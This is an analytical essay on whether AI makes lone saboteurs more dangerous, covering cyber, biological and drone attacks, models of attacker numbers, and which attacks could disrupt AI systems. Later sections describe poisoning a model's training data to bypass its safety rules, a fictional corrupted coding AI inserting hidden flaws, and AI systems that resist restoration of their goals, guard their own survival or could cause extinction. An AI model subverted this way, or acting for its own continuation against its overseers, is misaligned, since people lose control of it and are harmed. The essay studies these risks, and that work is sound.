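Neither AISI's tests nor OpenAI's rating measures what a novice could do. Specialists set up the evaluations, gave the models what they needed and knew how to interpret the output. A lone saboteur would have to choose a target, break in, stay unnoticed for long enough, and use that access to cause damage the victim could not quickly undo. AISI cautions that its results do not show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

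The novice would also need access to a suitable model. OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first, then extend them to more people doing defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work.

Restrictions like these may only delay the problem. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that a given level of AI performance gets cheaper to produce over time. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If the pattern continues, many more organisations will be able to build a model with Astra's present abilities, and some of them will release it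 without safeguards.

### When defenders get the same tools

Defenders can also use AI to look for software flaws, so attacks may not get easier overall. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both grow stronger. It models a piece of software with N undiscovered flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N useful flaws, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N.

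If an attacker and a defender search equally hard for the same ten flaws, the attacker can use only the ones the defender misses. When each side finds one flaw at random, the attacker can expect 0.9 useful flaws on average. That rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine each and zero at ten. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, for example, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

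This result depends on the strong simplifying assumptions that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If similar AI tools lead both sides to the same flaws, defenders do better than the model predicts. If programmers create flaws faster than anyone can find them, the stage that favours defenders may never come. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but an organisation that is slow to install the fix remains exposed.

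A lone saboteur is also unlikely to put as much effort into finding flaws as a big software company. If the attacker finds one of ten flaws and the defender finds nine, the attacker expects only 0.1 useful flaws. That is reassuring for targets with capable defenders, but much less so for a small water company running old software.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, makes a much broader claim, that new technology seldom changes the balance between attack and defence. Part of his evidence is that death rates in conflicts show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply, accepts that there is no apparent trend but objects that conflict deaths do not measure this balance. The objection seems right, and it is especially important for lone saboteurs. States and organised armies cause most deaths in war, so individuals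 could become many times more dangerous without visibly changing the totals.

Cyberattacks probably take less skill than they used to. Someone with a strong model and few restrictions on its use can now get work done that recently required an expert. It is uncertain whether that person would succeed more often against a defended system, and this could change in either direction as defenders adopt the same tools. The tests do not measure harm, so they are not evidence that a successful attack by one person does more damage than before.

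### Biological and chemical weapons

A small fall in difficulty would matter most in biology, because a pathogen can spread far beyond the place of release. The most direct evidence on whether AI can replace laboratory training comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn skills that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them had access to the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

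Four people in the LLM group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. So few people succeeded that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that a trial this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

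Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group than in the other group got that far. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that the main result was inconclusive, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

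The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. But they had less time than a determined attacker, who could keep practising for years. The models, tested with their safety filters turned off, were the leading ones of June to August 2025 and are now out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

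AISI has reported a much larger effect on planning. In its tests, non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings may well be compatible, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. Hong and colleagues also found that AI helped people get started more than it helped them finish.

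Would-be attackers have long struggled to carry out their plans. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme ever found outside a state, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. The cult failed repeatedly but kept trying. It then turned to, or persisted with, chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

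Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult Aum Shinrikyo that drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), describes the difficulties the cult ran into. At the launch of the first edition, Danzig said that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas someone with suitable training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). That hands-on feel is an example of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people struggle to put into words or learn from a page.

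Aum had several people working on its weapons, so a lone saboteur in the 1990s would normally have had less to work with. The exception is an individual who already has the know-how. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the Justice Department. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a medical researcher for the US Army, was solely responsible. He died in an apparent suicide in 2008 as investigators were closing in on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, so no court tested the case against him.

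If the FBI was right, the letters were the work of an insider, not a novice. Together with Aum's failures, they suggest that lack of skill was a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Two cases are very few to generalise from, though, and some of the skill may be less scarce than biologists assume. In the trial, more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive in a laboratory, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

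In the years after the Tokyo attack, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). They were wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates but a weaker reason to expect safety now, because nobody at the time could ask an AI model for help when an experiment went wrong.

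So the premise is unproven for biological weapons. AI has made planning easier, but the one large trial of practical work found no clear increase in completed work, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. The potential harm is so great that even a modest increase in the success rate could matter, as in Bostrom's example of the five people and the biological agent. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work, so their model does not show that defence against them will eventually catch up. The Tokyo attack shows what a well-resourced group could do with chemical weapons 30 years ago, but not whether the task has since become easier for one person.

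### Physical attacks and drones

The price of equipment was rarely the obstacle to physical attacks. The lone attackers and suspects in the cases from 2020 to 2026 used ordinary tools, homemade devices and vehicles. Those cases show no steady rise in the harm done by one person, and the oldest, the Nashville bombing, caused the most widespread outage.

Cheap drones are the most plausible reason to expect a change. A basic consumer drone costs a few hundred dollars. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that a coordinated swarm might one day overwhelm a target's defences for orders of magnitude less than a modern fighter jet or warship costs, though they called such attacks speculative. Armies have since used small drones in huge numbers in Ukraine, but they have factories, trained crews and a steady supply of replacements, which a lone saboteur would lack.

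There is much less evidence about individuals. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed the runway at London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police never established who was responsible, and the runway was undamaged. Equipment costing a few hundred dollars can therefore cause a great deal of disruption, at least at an airport, but that is far from large-scale destruction.

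Defensive drones will also get cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that as swarms grow on both sides, they would favour the attacker at first and the defender later. To gain that later advantage, the defender would have to fill the airspace around a target with its own drones, which might be affordable for a military base but impractical for every electricity substation in a country.

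The premise that the means of large-scale harm are getting cheaper is weakest for physical attacks, because the means of serious local damage have long been cheap. Such attacks have still been rare, which suggests that few people want to carry them out, or that most would-be attackers never try.

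## How many people would try

Cheaper weapons could change a great deal if many people are willing to carry out attacks but lack the means, though they may change little if attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out.

The case for worry starts from the size of the population. Suppose N people have the means to carry out some attack, a fraction p of them attempt it in a given year, and a fraction q of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successes in a year is λ = Npq. If people act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − pq)^N, which is very close to e^(−λ) when pq is small, so the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−λ). The table uses one in a million for p and 5 percent for q as illustrations, not estimates.

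| People with the means (N) | Expected successes a year (λ) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 million | 5 | 99.3% |

People in the top and bottom rows are equally violent, but with a million capable people it takes about 14 years before a success is more likely than not, while with a hundred million there are about five successes a year.

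The physician Sotos (2017) used much the same arithmetic in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation survives once individuals can end it. His P is the yearly chance that one capable person sets off a weapon that never fails. It corresponds to pq here but also includes accidents. The median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by NP, where N is the number of capable people. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculates that if P is one in a million, the median is 231 years for 3,000 capable people and 23 years for 30,000.

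Sotos has some data on how many people might become capable. Almost 180,000 people wrote or co-wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, though he accepts that far fewer engineer organisms. His values for P are assumptions, ranging in his examples from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Across that range, the same formula can predict disaster within a year or safety for many centuries.

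A rough estimate is possible for attacks that need little skill, such as setting a fire, which nearly any adult could do. If a dozen people in the United States attack AI companies, data centres or their supporters in 2026, that would be about one in every 22 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults, far below the one in a million in the table. The assumed dozen allows for some cases that never made the news.

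That figure is a poor guide to how many people would use more powerful weapons. Someone who sees no point in scorching a gate might act if a single attempt could stop AI, but some people willing to damage property might refuse to kill. So p may change as weapons improve, because it depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed and what success would do.

### People who want to destroy everything

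Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He does not try to count them, but infers that they exist because people vary so much. In a large enough population, someone will be willing to take almost any given action, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. The danger comes from the people in this group who also have the means to do it.

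Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. But they add that an individual would find this much harder to do than a group would, and that the members of a group usually have to share the motive.

They think few ideologies could motivate someone to destroy humanity. One is the belief that destroying a corrupt world will bring in a better one. Another is an extreme environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease. The last is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that the aim is to minimise suffering, which could make ending all human life seem kind. They know of no violent group that has openly adopted this last view. They rate the chance of terrorists destroying humanity as extremely low in the near to medium term. That estimate depends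 partly on the work needing several people, and better tools could reduce the number.

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) classifies potential destroyers by asking who would press a doomsday button if everyone had one within reach. The classification contains superintelligent AI, rogue states, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and people with idiosyncratic motives, whom Torres considers arguably the most numerous.

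A person who would press a button that kills everyone must be willing to die and must want everyone else to die too. Most political terrorists meet neither condition, because a nationalist, for example, needs a nation to survive. Torres found no notable group that met both. The Aum Shinrikyo cult expected its members to survive Armageddon, and the 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 killed only themselves.

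Some people would rather end industrial civilisation than humanity. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy the technological basis of society and accepted that people might die as a result. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off a global war, and causing extinction.

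Torres judges that several real attackers, including the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, would probably have pressed the button, but this is a guess. A teenager who hates his classmates may not hate everyone else, and wanting to kill in a rage is different from sustaining that wish through years of laboratory work.

### People who want to stop AI

None of Torres's four aims quite describes somebody who wants to stop AI. Such a person could succeed by wrecking computers. Many people oppose AI because they want to protect humans, so they might regard every human death as a failure, and an engineered pandemic would defeat their purpose. Someone who wants everyone dead would gain little from an outage at a data centre. For attacks on data centres, p is therefore the share of capable people who would damage property to stop AI, and we can infer little from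 it about how many would release a pathogen.

Opponents of AI are probably far more numerous. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey in which only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. If distrust alone made people violent, there would be millions of attackers, so researchers have to explain why a few people become violent when nearly everyone else with the same complaint does not.

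Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, studies what he calls anti-technology extremism. According to his profile at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, he places it on the fringes of insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism in his 2025 book, but argues that it could grow. He told The National (2025) that job losses and AI's burden on power grids and the environment could make it easy for anti-technology groups to co-opt parts of the far left and far right.

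Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, has a framework for how AI itself produces grievances. As Abrams describes it, these grievances concern the economic order, the power of the state and other institutions, and social and personal life. The framework also includes two conditions that raise the risk of violence: an "accountability gap", when people cannot tell who is responsible for a harm, and a "tempo problem", when technology changes faster than regulators or courts can respond. Abrams concludes that opposition to AI, which used to be attached to other ideologies, is becoming a worldview of its own that can contribute to violence.

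This framework is more useful for explaining where anger comes from than for predicting who will attack, because millions of people have all three kinds of grievance. On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Nobody was hurt. Many of his constituents had loudly opposed the same project, but as Abrams points out, only one person turned to violence.

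The shooting and the alleged firebombing of Altman's home four days later also show that some opponents of AI are careless with human life. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone might think a few deaths are justified to prevent it. Warnings of catastrophe are common in public debate, and some come from the heads of AI companies.

Most organised critics of AI reject that reasoning, at least in public. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman's home. Such groups have good reason to mean it, because violence discredits their cause. They also give angry people something lawful to do. But the suspect had been active in PauseAI's forum, and a campaign group has little influence over someone who has drifted away from it. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as security threats.

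### Whether the willing people are also able

In the formula λ = Npq, p is the share of people with the means to attack who would try, which may differ from the share in the general population. If one person in a million would try, there are 8,000 would-be attackers among the world's 8 billion people. If a million people have the means, and willingness is unrelated to having them, about one of those 8,000 will have the means. If would-be attackers are only a tenth as likely as other people to have the means, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the risk is ten times lower.

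There are plausible reasons for a negative correlation of this kind. Advanced skills take years of patience and cooperation to acquire, and people who have them usually have careers to lose. Severe mental illness can make a long project hard to finish. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that groups seeking to destroy humanity have had ambitions far beyond their capability.

Some evidence points the other way. The largest group among members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement known for sabotage, was well-educated and technologically literate men, according to a source that Torres cites. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was a government scientist. A person can also learn a skill in order to attack with it. Sotos recognises that his model fails for such a person, because they are almost certain to try. If p is one in a million, one such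 person making an attempt each year adds as much risk as a million ordinary experts.

A negative correlation could also disappear as tools improve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million experts each have a one in ten million chance of attempting an attack in a year. AI tools then give the same means to nine million people without that training, each with a one in a million chance. The number of capable people rises tenfold, but expected attempts rise from 0.1 to 9.1 a year. Even if the newcomers' attempts are only a tenth as likely to succeed as the experts', expected successes rise tenfold. The safety record of trained biologists is therefore weak evidence about how everyone else would behave with the same means.

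In recent known cases, lone attackers have mostly not been very competent. Pendley had no working bomb of his own, the Mesa suspect suffered severe burns, and most of the devices in the German grid attacks seem to have failed. Small groups have similar trouble. The Columbine attackers planted propane bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students in it, and none of the bombs exploded.

Several attackers or suspects also gave some warning. Pendley described his plan to an informant, and a woman who knew Warner told the police about a bomb more than a year before he used one. Attackers probably talk less often than these cases suggest, because talking is one way plots come to light, and someone who kept quiet and then gave up would not appear in the record.

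### Waves of attacks

The formula also assumes that people decide independently. Bostrom expects that after one successful attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would know of the idea and more of them would consider it. The attacks on the homes of Gibson and Altman came within a week of each other, though nothing published links them.

Imitation concentrates attacks in certain years, even if the average number stays the same. If λ is 0.5 every year, the chance of at least one success in any year is 39 percent. If λ is instead 0.1 in nine years out of ten and 4.1 in the tenth, the average is still 0.5, but the chance of a success in a randomly chosen year falls to about 18 percent. A company could easily mistake the quiet years for proof that it was safe, and then have to repair several sites at once in the bad year.

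### People excluded by a settlement

Whether life under a settlement with AI systems would raise or lower p is uncertain, and arguments from present-day politics point both ways.

All the grievances in Veilleux-Lepage's framework could get worse. People would have lost economic importance and political control, and many would have lost the work that gave their lives structure. The accountability gap might become permanent, because humans could not vote an AI system out of office. Abrams argues that some people turn to violence when their government stops responding to them. She recommends measures such as the moratoriums on new data centres that 14 American states are considering, but people without power could not count on such concessions.

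Religion might add to the danger. In *Agential Risks*, Torres draws on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who finds that apocalyptic ideas tend to spread when people feel that their identity and dignity are under threat, cannot accept losing, and see no ordinary human way out. Rule by machines could produce all three conditions. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and he thinks that totalitarian repression creates some of its members. His main example is a character in a novel, so this is a hypothesis about how people become radical rather than a measurement.

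Comfort could lower p. If Barnett is right that humans could live well on a tiny fraction of a much richer world, most people would have homes, health care and leisure to lose, and fewer would have money worries. Later generations would also have no memory of human rule. Resignation could lower p too, because people who expect an attack to achieve nothing have less reason to risk their lives on it. It would not deter someone who wanted revenge and never expected to win.

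Most people would probably react with comfort or resignation, but λ depends on the few who react differently. Some of the motives on Bostrom's list, such as delusion and curiosity, have little to do with politics, and a generous settlement would not remove them. Suppose a hundred million people have the means and political grievance accounts for nine-tenths of all attempts. A settlement that ended all of those grievances would cut λ from 5 to 0.5, and the chance of at least one success in a year would still be 39 percent.

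## Which attacks can reach an AI system: physical, cyber and biological

Whether an attack affects an AI system depends on what the system needs, how long it can do without each of those things, and how quickly someone can replace what was lost. A fire at a substation can do all the damage the attacker intended and still not affect a data centre that draws its power from another substation.

### What an AI system needs

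An AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training. To run the model, a data centre loads the weights onto specialised chips, powers and cools the chips, and exchanges questions and answers with users over a network. People repair the machines, run the power stations and make the spare parts.

| Need | What happens without it | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The machines stop | At once, or when backup power runs out |
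| Cooling | The chips must slow down or shut off | Soon |
| Networks | The machines work but users cannot reach them | At once |
| Chips | Computing capacity falls | At once |
| Stored weights | The model cannot run, unless another copy exists | The next time a machine has to load them |
| Replacement parts | Capacity shrinks as equipment wears out | Over months or years |
| Human labour | Faults go unrepaired, and fuel and parts stop arriving | After days or years, depending on the job |

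*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives a similar list in its model of how countries compete over AI: chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. In the model, a country can use only as many chips as its electricity and water supplies allow. An attacker can exploit the same dependence by causing a blackout, which stops the chips without anyone going near them. But the chips are undamaged and can run again when the power returns.

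Data and researchers matter mostly for building the next model. If a company lost all its researchers, its existing models could go on answering questions as long as technicians kept the machines working. An attack on data or researchers would therefore mostly delay new AI rather than stop the AI already in use.

### Interruption, destruction, corruption and erasure

Information security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data free of tampering) and availability (keeping a service running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. Theft of a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and the thief may misuse the copy, but this section leaves theft aside because the owner still has the original and the system keeps running. Four other kinds of loss can stop the system or keep it from running properly.

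An interruption does the least harm, because it ends when the power or the network comes back. A company loses some revenue and perhaps some customers. Where several AI systems balance one another, a week offline could be more serious, because rivals might take advantage of it.

Destroyed hardware takes longer to recover from because someone has to make new chips. The research group AI Impacts describes the chip supply chain as among the most complicated ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. The owner loses computing capacity but still has the model if a copy of the weights survives elsewhere and there are other chips to run it on.

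Corruption leaves the machines running but changes what the model does. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should reveal sabotage fairly easily, but a subverted model may behave normally until particular conditions arise. The owner can reload an earlier version if they know when the tampering began. If the tampering happened during training, they may have to find the bad data and retrain the model.

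Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator tampered with public data used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, which let users get around its safety rules. So a lone individual can alter a widely used model without entering any building. The change weakened a safeguard but did not disable the model, and a researcher exposing a flaw has different aims from a saboteur.

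For an AI system pursuing its own goals, corruption could be worse than a long outage. If an attacker changed those goals, the altered system might resist attempts to restore the original ones. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though they expect this could change soon.

An attacker can permanently erase a model only by destroying every copy of its weights, including any stored offline. Copies are exact and cheap compared with training, and once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody knows where all the copies are. A developer that lost every copy but still had its data, code and staff could train a similar model, though at great expense. An AI system acting for itself might not consider that survival.

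None of the nine attacks and plots from 2020 to 2026 came close to erasing an AI system. It is hard to see how one person could do that without already having insider access to the copies.

### Comparing the three kinds of attack

| | Physical | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it damages | Buildings, machines and cables | Software, data and weights, and occasionally machines | People |
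| Whether one attack spreads | Rarely beyond one site and whatever depends on it | To any reachable site with the same flaw | From person to person, possibly worldwide |
| Recovery | Days for many services, much longer for specialised equipment | Hours to weeks with clean copies, longer for a corrupted model | Months or years, and the deaths are permanent |
| Harm to the attacker's own side | Mostly local | Anyone who relies on the same systems | Potentially everyone, including the attacker |

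Physical attacks can reach data centres. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against them. A state can repeat such attacks, but a lone saboteur has to start again at every site, with the police looking for them after the first attack.

Physical damage is slow to repair, but service may return long before the repair is complete. After the arson in south-west Berlin in January 2026, most households had power again in about four days. Operators can often reroute electricity, and they can sometimes move computing work to another building. If a hall of chips is destroyed, though, its work can't move if every other hall is full.

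A cyberattack can spread with much less effort than a physical attack. Once an attacker has worked out how to exploit a piece of software, attacking each additional site that runs it may take almost no extra work. Recovery is often quicker too, because the machines are usually intact and their owners can reinstall clean software.

The exception is an attack on something that is hard to restart, such as an electricity grid. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), a proposal for a backup communications network for grids, warns that a full restart after a cyberattack could take days or weeks. The grid cannot operate without the communications network that coordinates the restart, and that network needs power itself. An attacker who is still inside the grid's computer systems could also block the restart. Meanwhile, backup generators break down or run out of fuel. Software can also wreck machinery,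 as Stuxnet did in Iran's nuclear programme, but states carried out that attack.

Most people who want to stop AI would also have to consider who else an attack would hurt. The Berlin blackout left households without heat, and a large cyberattack could do the same to people in many countries, some of whom might share the attacker's views. A pathogen would leave the machines unharmed and kill the people whom many opponents of AI want to protect.

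### Whether AI-run defence closes the cyber route

An AI system that defends itself might make cyberattacks by individuals nearly hopeless. It could search its own software for flaws around the clock, monitor every connection, and isolate an infected machine before a human defender had read the alert. It would also have far more computing power than one person. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, an attacker has none left to exploit once the defender has found them all, and a future AI system might get much closer to finding them all than any company has.

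Efficient organisations tend to use the same software everywhere, so a single flaw can expose every site. Using different software at each site makes small losses more common but total loss extremely unlikely. Suppose ten data centres run one program and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in it. The chance that all ten are exposed is then 10 percent. If each ran a different program, each with its own 10 percent chance of a usable flaw, the attacker would still reach one site on average, and the chance of reaching at least one would rise to 65 percent. But the chance of reaching all ten would fall to one in ten billion.

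Using AI for defence could add to the uniformity. If one model checks all the code, it will probably miss the same types of flaw everywhere, so a million copies of it would add much less protection than a million independent reviewers. Someone could also corrupt the model itself.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which a few AI systems write about 95 percent of new code at the leading American technology companies. Foreign intelligence officers corrupt one of these systems, which then puts subtle flaws into the programs it writes for American customers. The system's developer discovers the problem nine months later. By then nobody can tell safe code from unsafe code, so companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of work.

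The scenario shows how far a single corruption might spread, but not that a lone saboteur could cause it, because its attackers work for a state with billions of dollars to spend. Uniformity also helps the defender, because a single fix works at every site. AI actors could have unrelated models check each other's work. A world with several rival AI systems might already have some of this variety, unless the systems all descend from the same model or use the same equipment.

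AI-run defence would probably keep most lone attackers out of well-run systems. Those who still got in could do more damage where everything runs on the same software.

### How long AI would last without workers

Better software does not protect people from disease. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that investing heavily in defensive technology would keep the world safe, because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Matthew Barnett, who is optimistic about bargaining.) But a pathogen cannot infect a chip, so it can threaten an AI system only by killing or disabling workers the system needs, by harming people it serves or values, or by giving someone a threat to coerce it with.

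In 2025 the think tank RAND examined the loss of workers from the opposite direction, asking whether AI could exterminate humanity using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They found that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but they could not rule it out for pathogens.

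Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid detection, and the ability to carry on without humans. At present it lacks the last. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. RAND was writing about an AI system that kills people, but power stations left without staff would also fail if a human saboteur had released the pathogen.

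The failure would probably take weeks. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes a hypothetical severe pandemic in which illness, death, quarantine and fear keep workers at home. Electricity companies can't repair storm damage promptly, which leads to several small blackouts. Eventually an imbalance between supply and demand shuts down power stations, and too few staff are available to restart them. This larger blackout cuts off telephones, the internet, water supplies and fuel production, and without those nobody can deliver the parts to repair the grid. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how regions would cope with global catastrophes, also predicts that extreme biological events would remove essential workers and break supply chains.

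If the power failed that quickly, the durability of the chips would hardly matter. AI Impacts estimates that the graphics processors used for AI last about five to seven years. If a company had bought its chips evenly over the past six years and each lasted six, half would be gone after three years without replacements. An AI system with its own solar panels and a few capable robots could keep running after the grid failed, and might make its chips last much longer by running them gently and scavenging spares. It would then have years to learn how to make new ones. Today's AI systems cannot do this, because nobody has given them such robots.

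All these estimates concern an extreme disaster. Covid-19 disrupted work across the world for months without bringing down the power grids of rich countries. The number of people who stay away from work matters as much as the number who die, so an AI actor could reduce the danger by giving essential staff protective equipment and a safe place to work.

The number of workers an AI system needs is uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees. Cotra says she would like somebody to map who does what.

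Her guess still gives a sense of scale. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. If AI needs 30 million workers and they died at the same rate, 3,000 would be left, scattered around the world and mostly without colleagues who knew related jobs. Humanity could survive such losses, but the AI industry could not. A pathogen that killed 2 percent of people would cause one of the worst pandemics in history, but it would leave 29.4 million of the workers, and the industry could survive.

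### How robots would close the labour route

In January 2026 Cotra defined a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Clever enough AI would not be sufficient, because if people still built and maintained the power stations, AI systems capable of doing that work might fail to deploy enough robots before the grid went down.

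She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Their main disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by poor control software than by poor bodies, so better AI could make them useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem. The human hand can feel and adjust to small forces as no current robot can, and a human body works for decades with little outside repair. Six years before the discussion, he reported on small delivery robots that already seemed to work well, and they are still not widespread.

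Whether robots could replace the human workers AI needs depends on how many are built, how long they last and how well they can use their hands. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If output doubled every year for ten years, about 20 million would be built in total, which is in the same range as her guess for the number of workers AI needs. But if each lasted only a year, only about 10 million would still work, and robots with clumsy hands could not replace workers one for one. Production might also double more slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical work will start to be automated later than mental work, and that the process will be slower, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect.

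Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do those jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

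Microsoft is already developing robots that handle cables and clean and install optical fibre. Its stated goal is data centres that maintain themselves. Such data centres would remove only a small part of the dependence on human workers, since most of the tens of millions of workers involved presumably work in power generation, mining, manufacturing and transport.

Harming an AI system by spreading disease among the workers it depends on would become harder well before the system stopped needing human workers. Cotra imagines a stage at which thousands of people do the remaining odd jobs, some following instructions through an earpiece. An AI actor could protect a few thousand people from disease much more easily than tens of millions. Lee doubts that the number would fall so low, because the jobs are spread out. If a robot can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has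 to be at that mine to do the rest.

### Three cases

While an AI system depends on human labour, a deadly pathogen threatens it almost as much as it threatens people. AI Impacts argues that an AI system with long-term goals would destroy itself if it killed everyone before testing that it could run its whole supply chain. It would therefore also have a strong motive to stop anyone else from releasing such a pathogen. It might coerce or persuade people to work for it, but it would still need particular workers in many countries to be alive and well.

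The AI system's interests would still differ from those of humans. It would need only enough workers with the right skills, so it could tolerate the deaths of children and retired people. It might focus on protecting power engineers and chip makers and leave everyone else without help.

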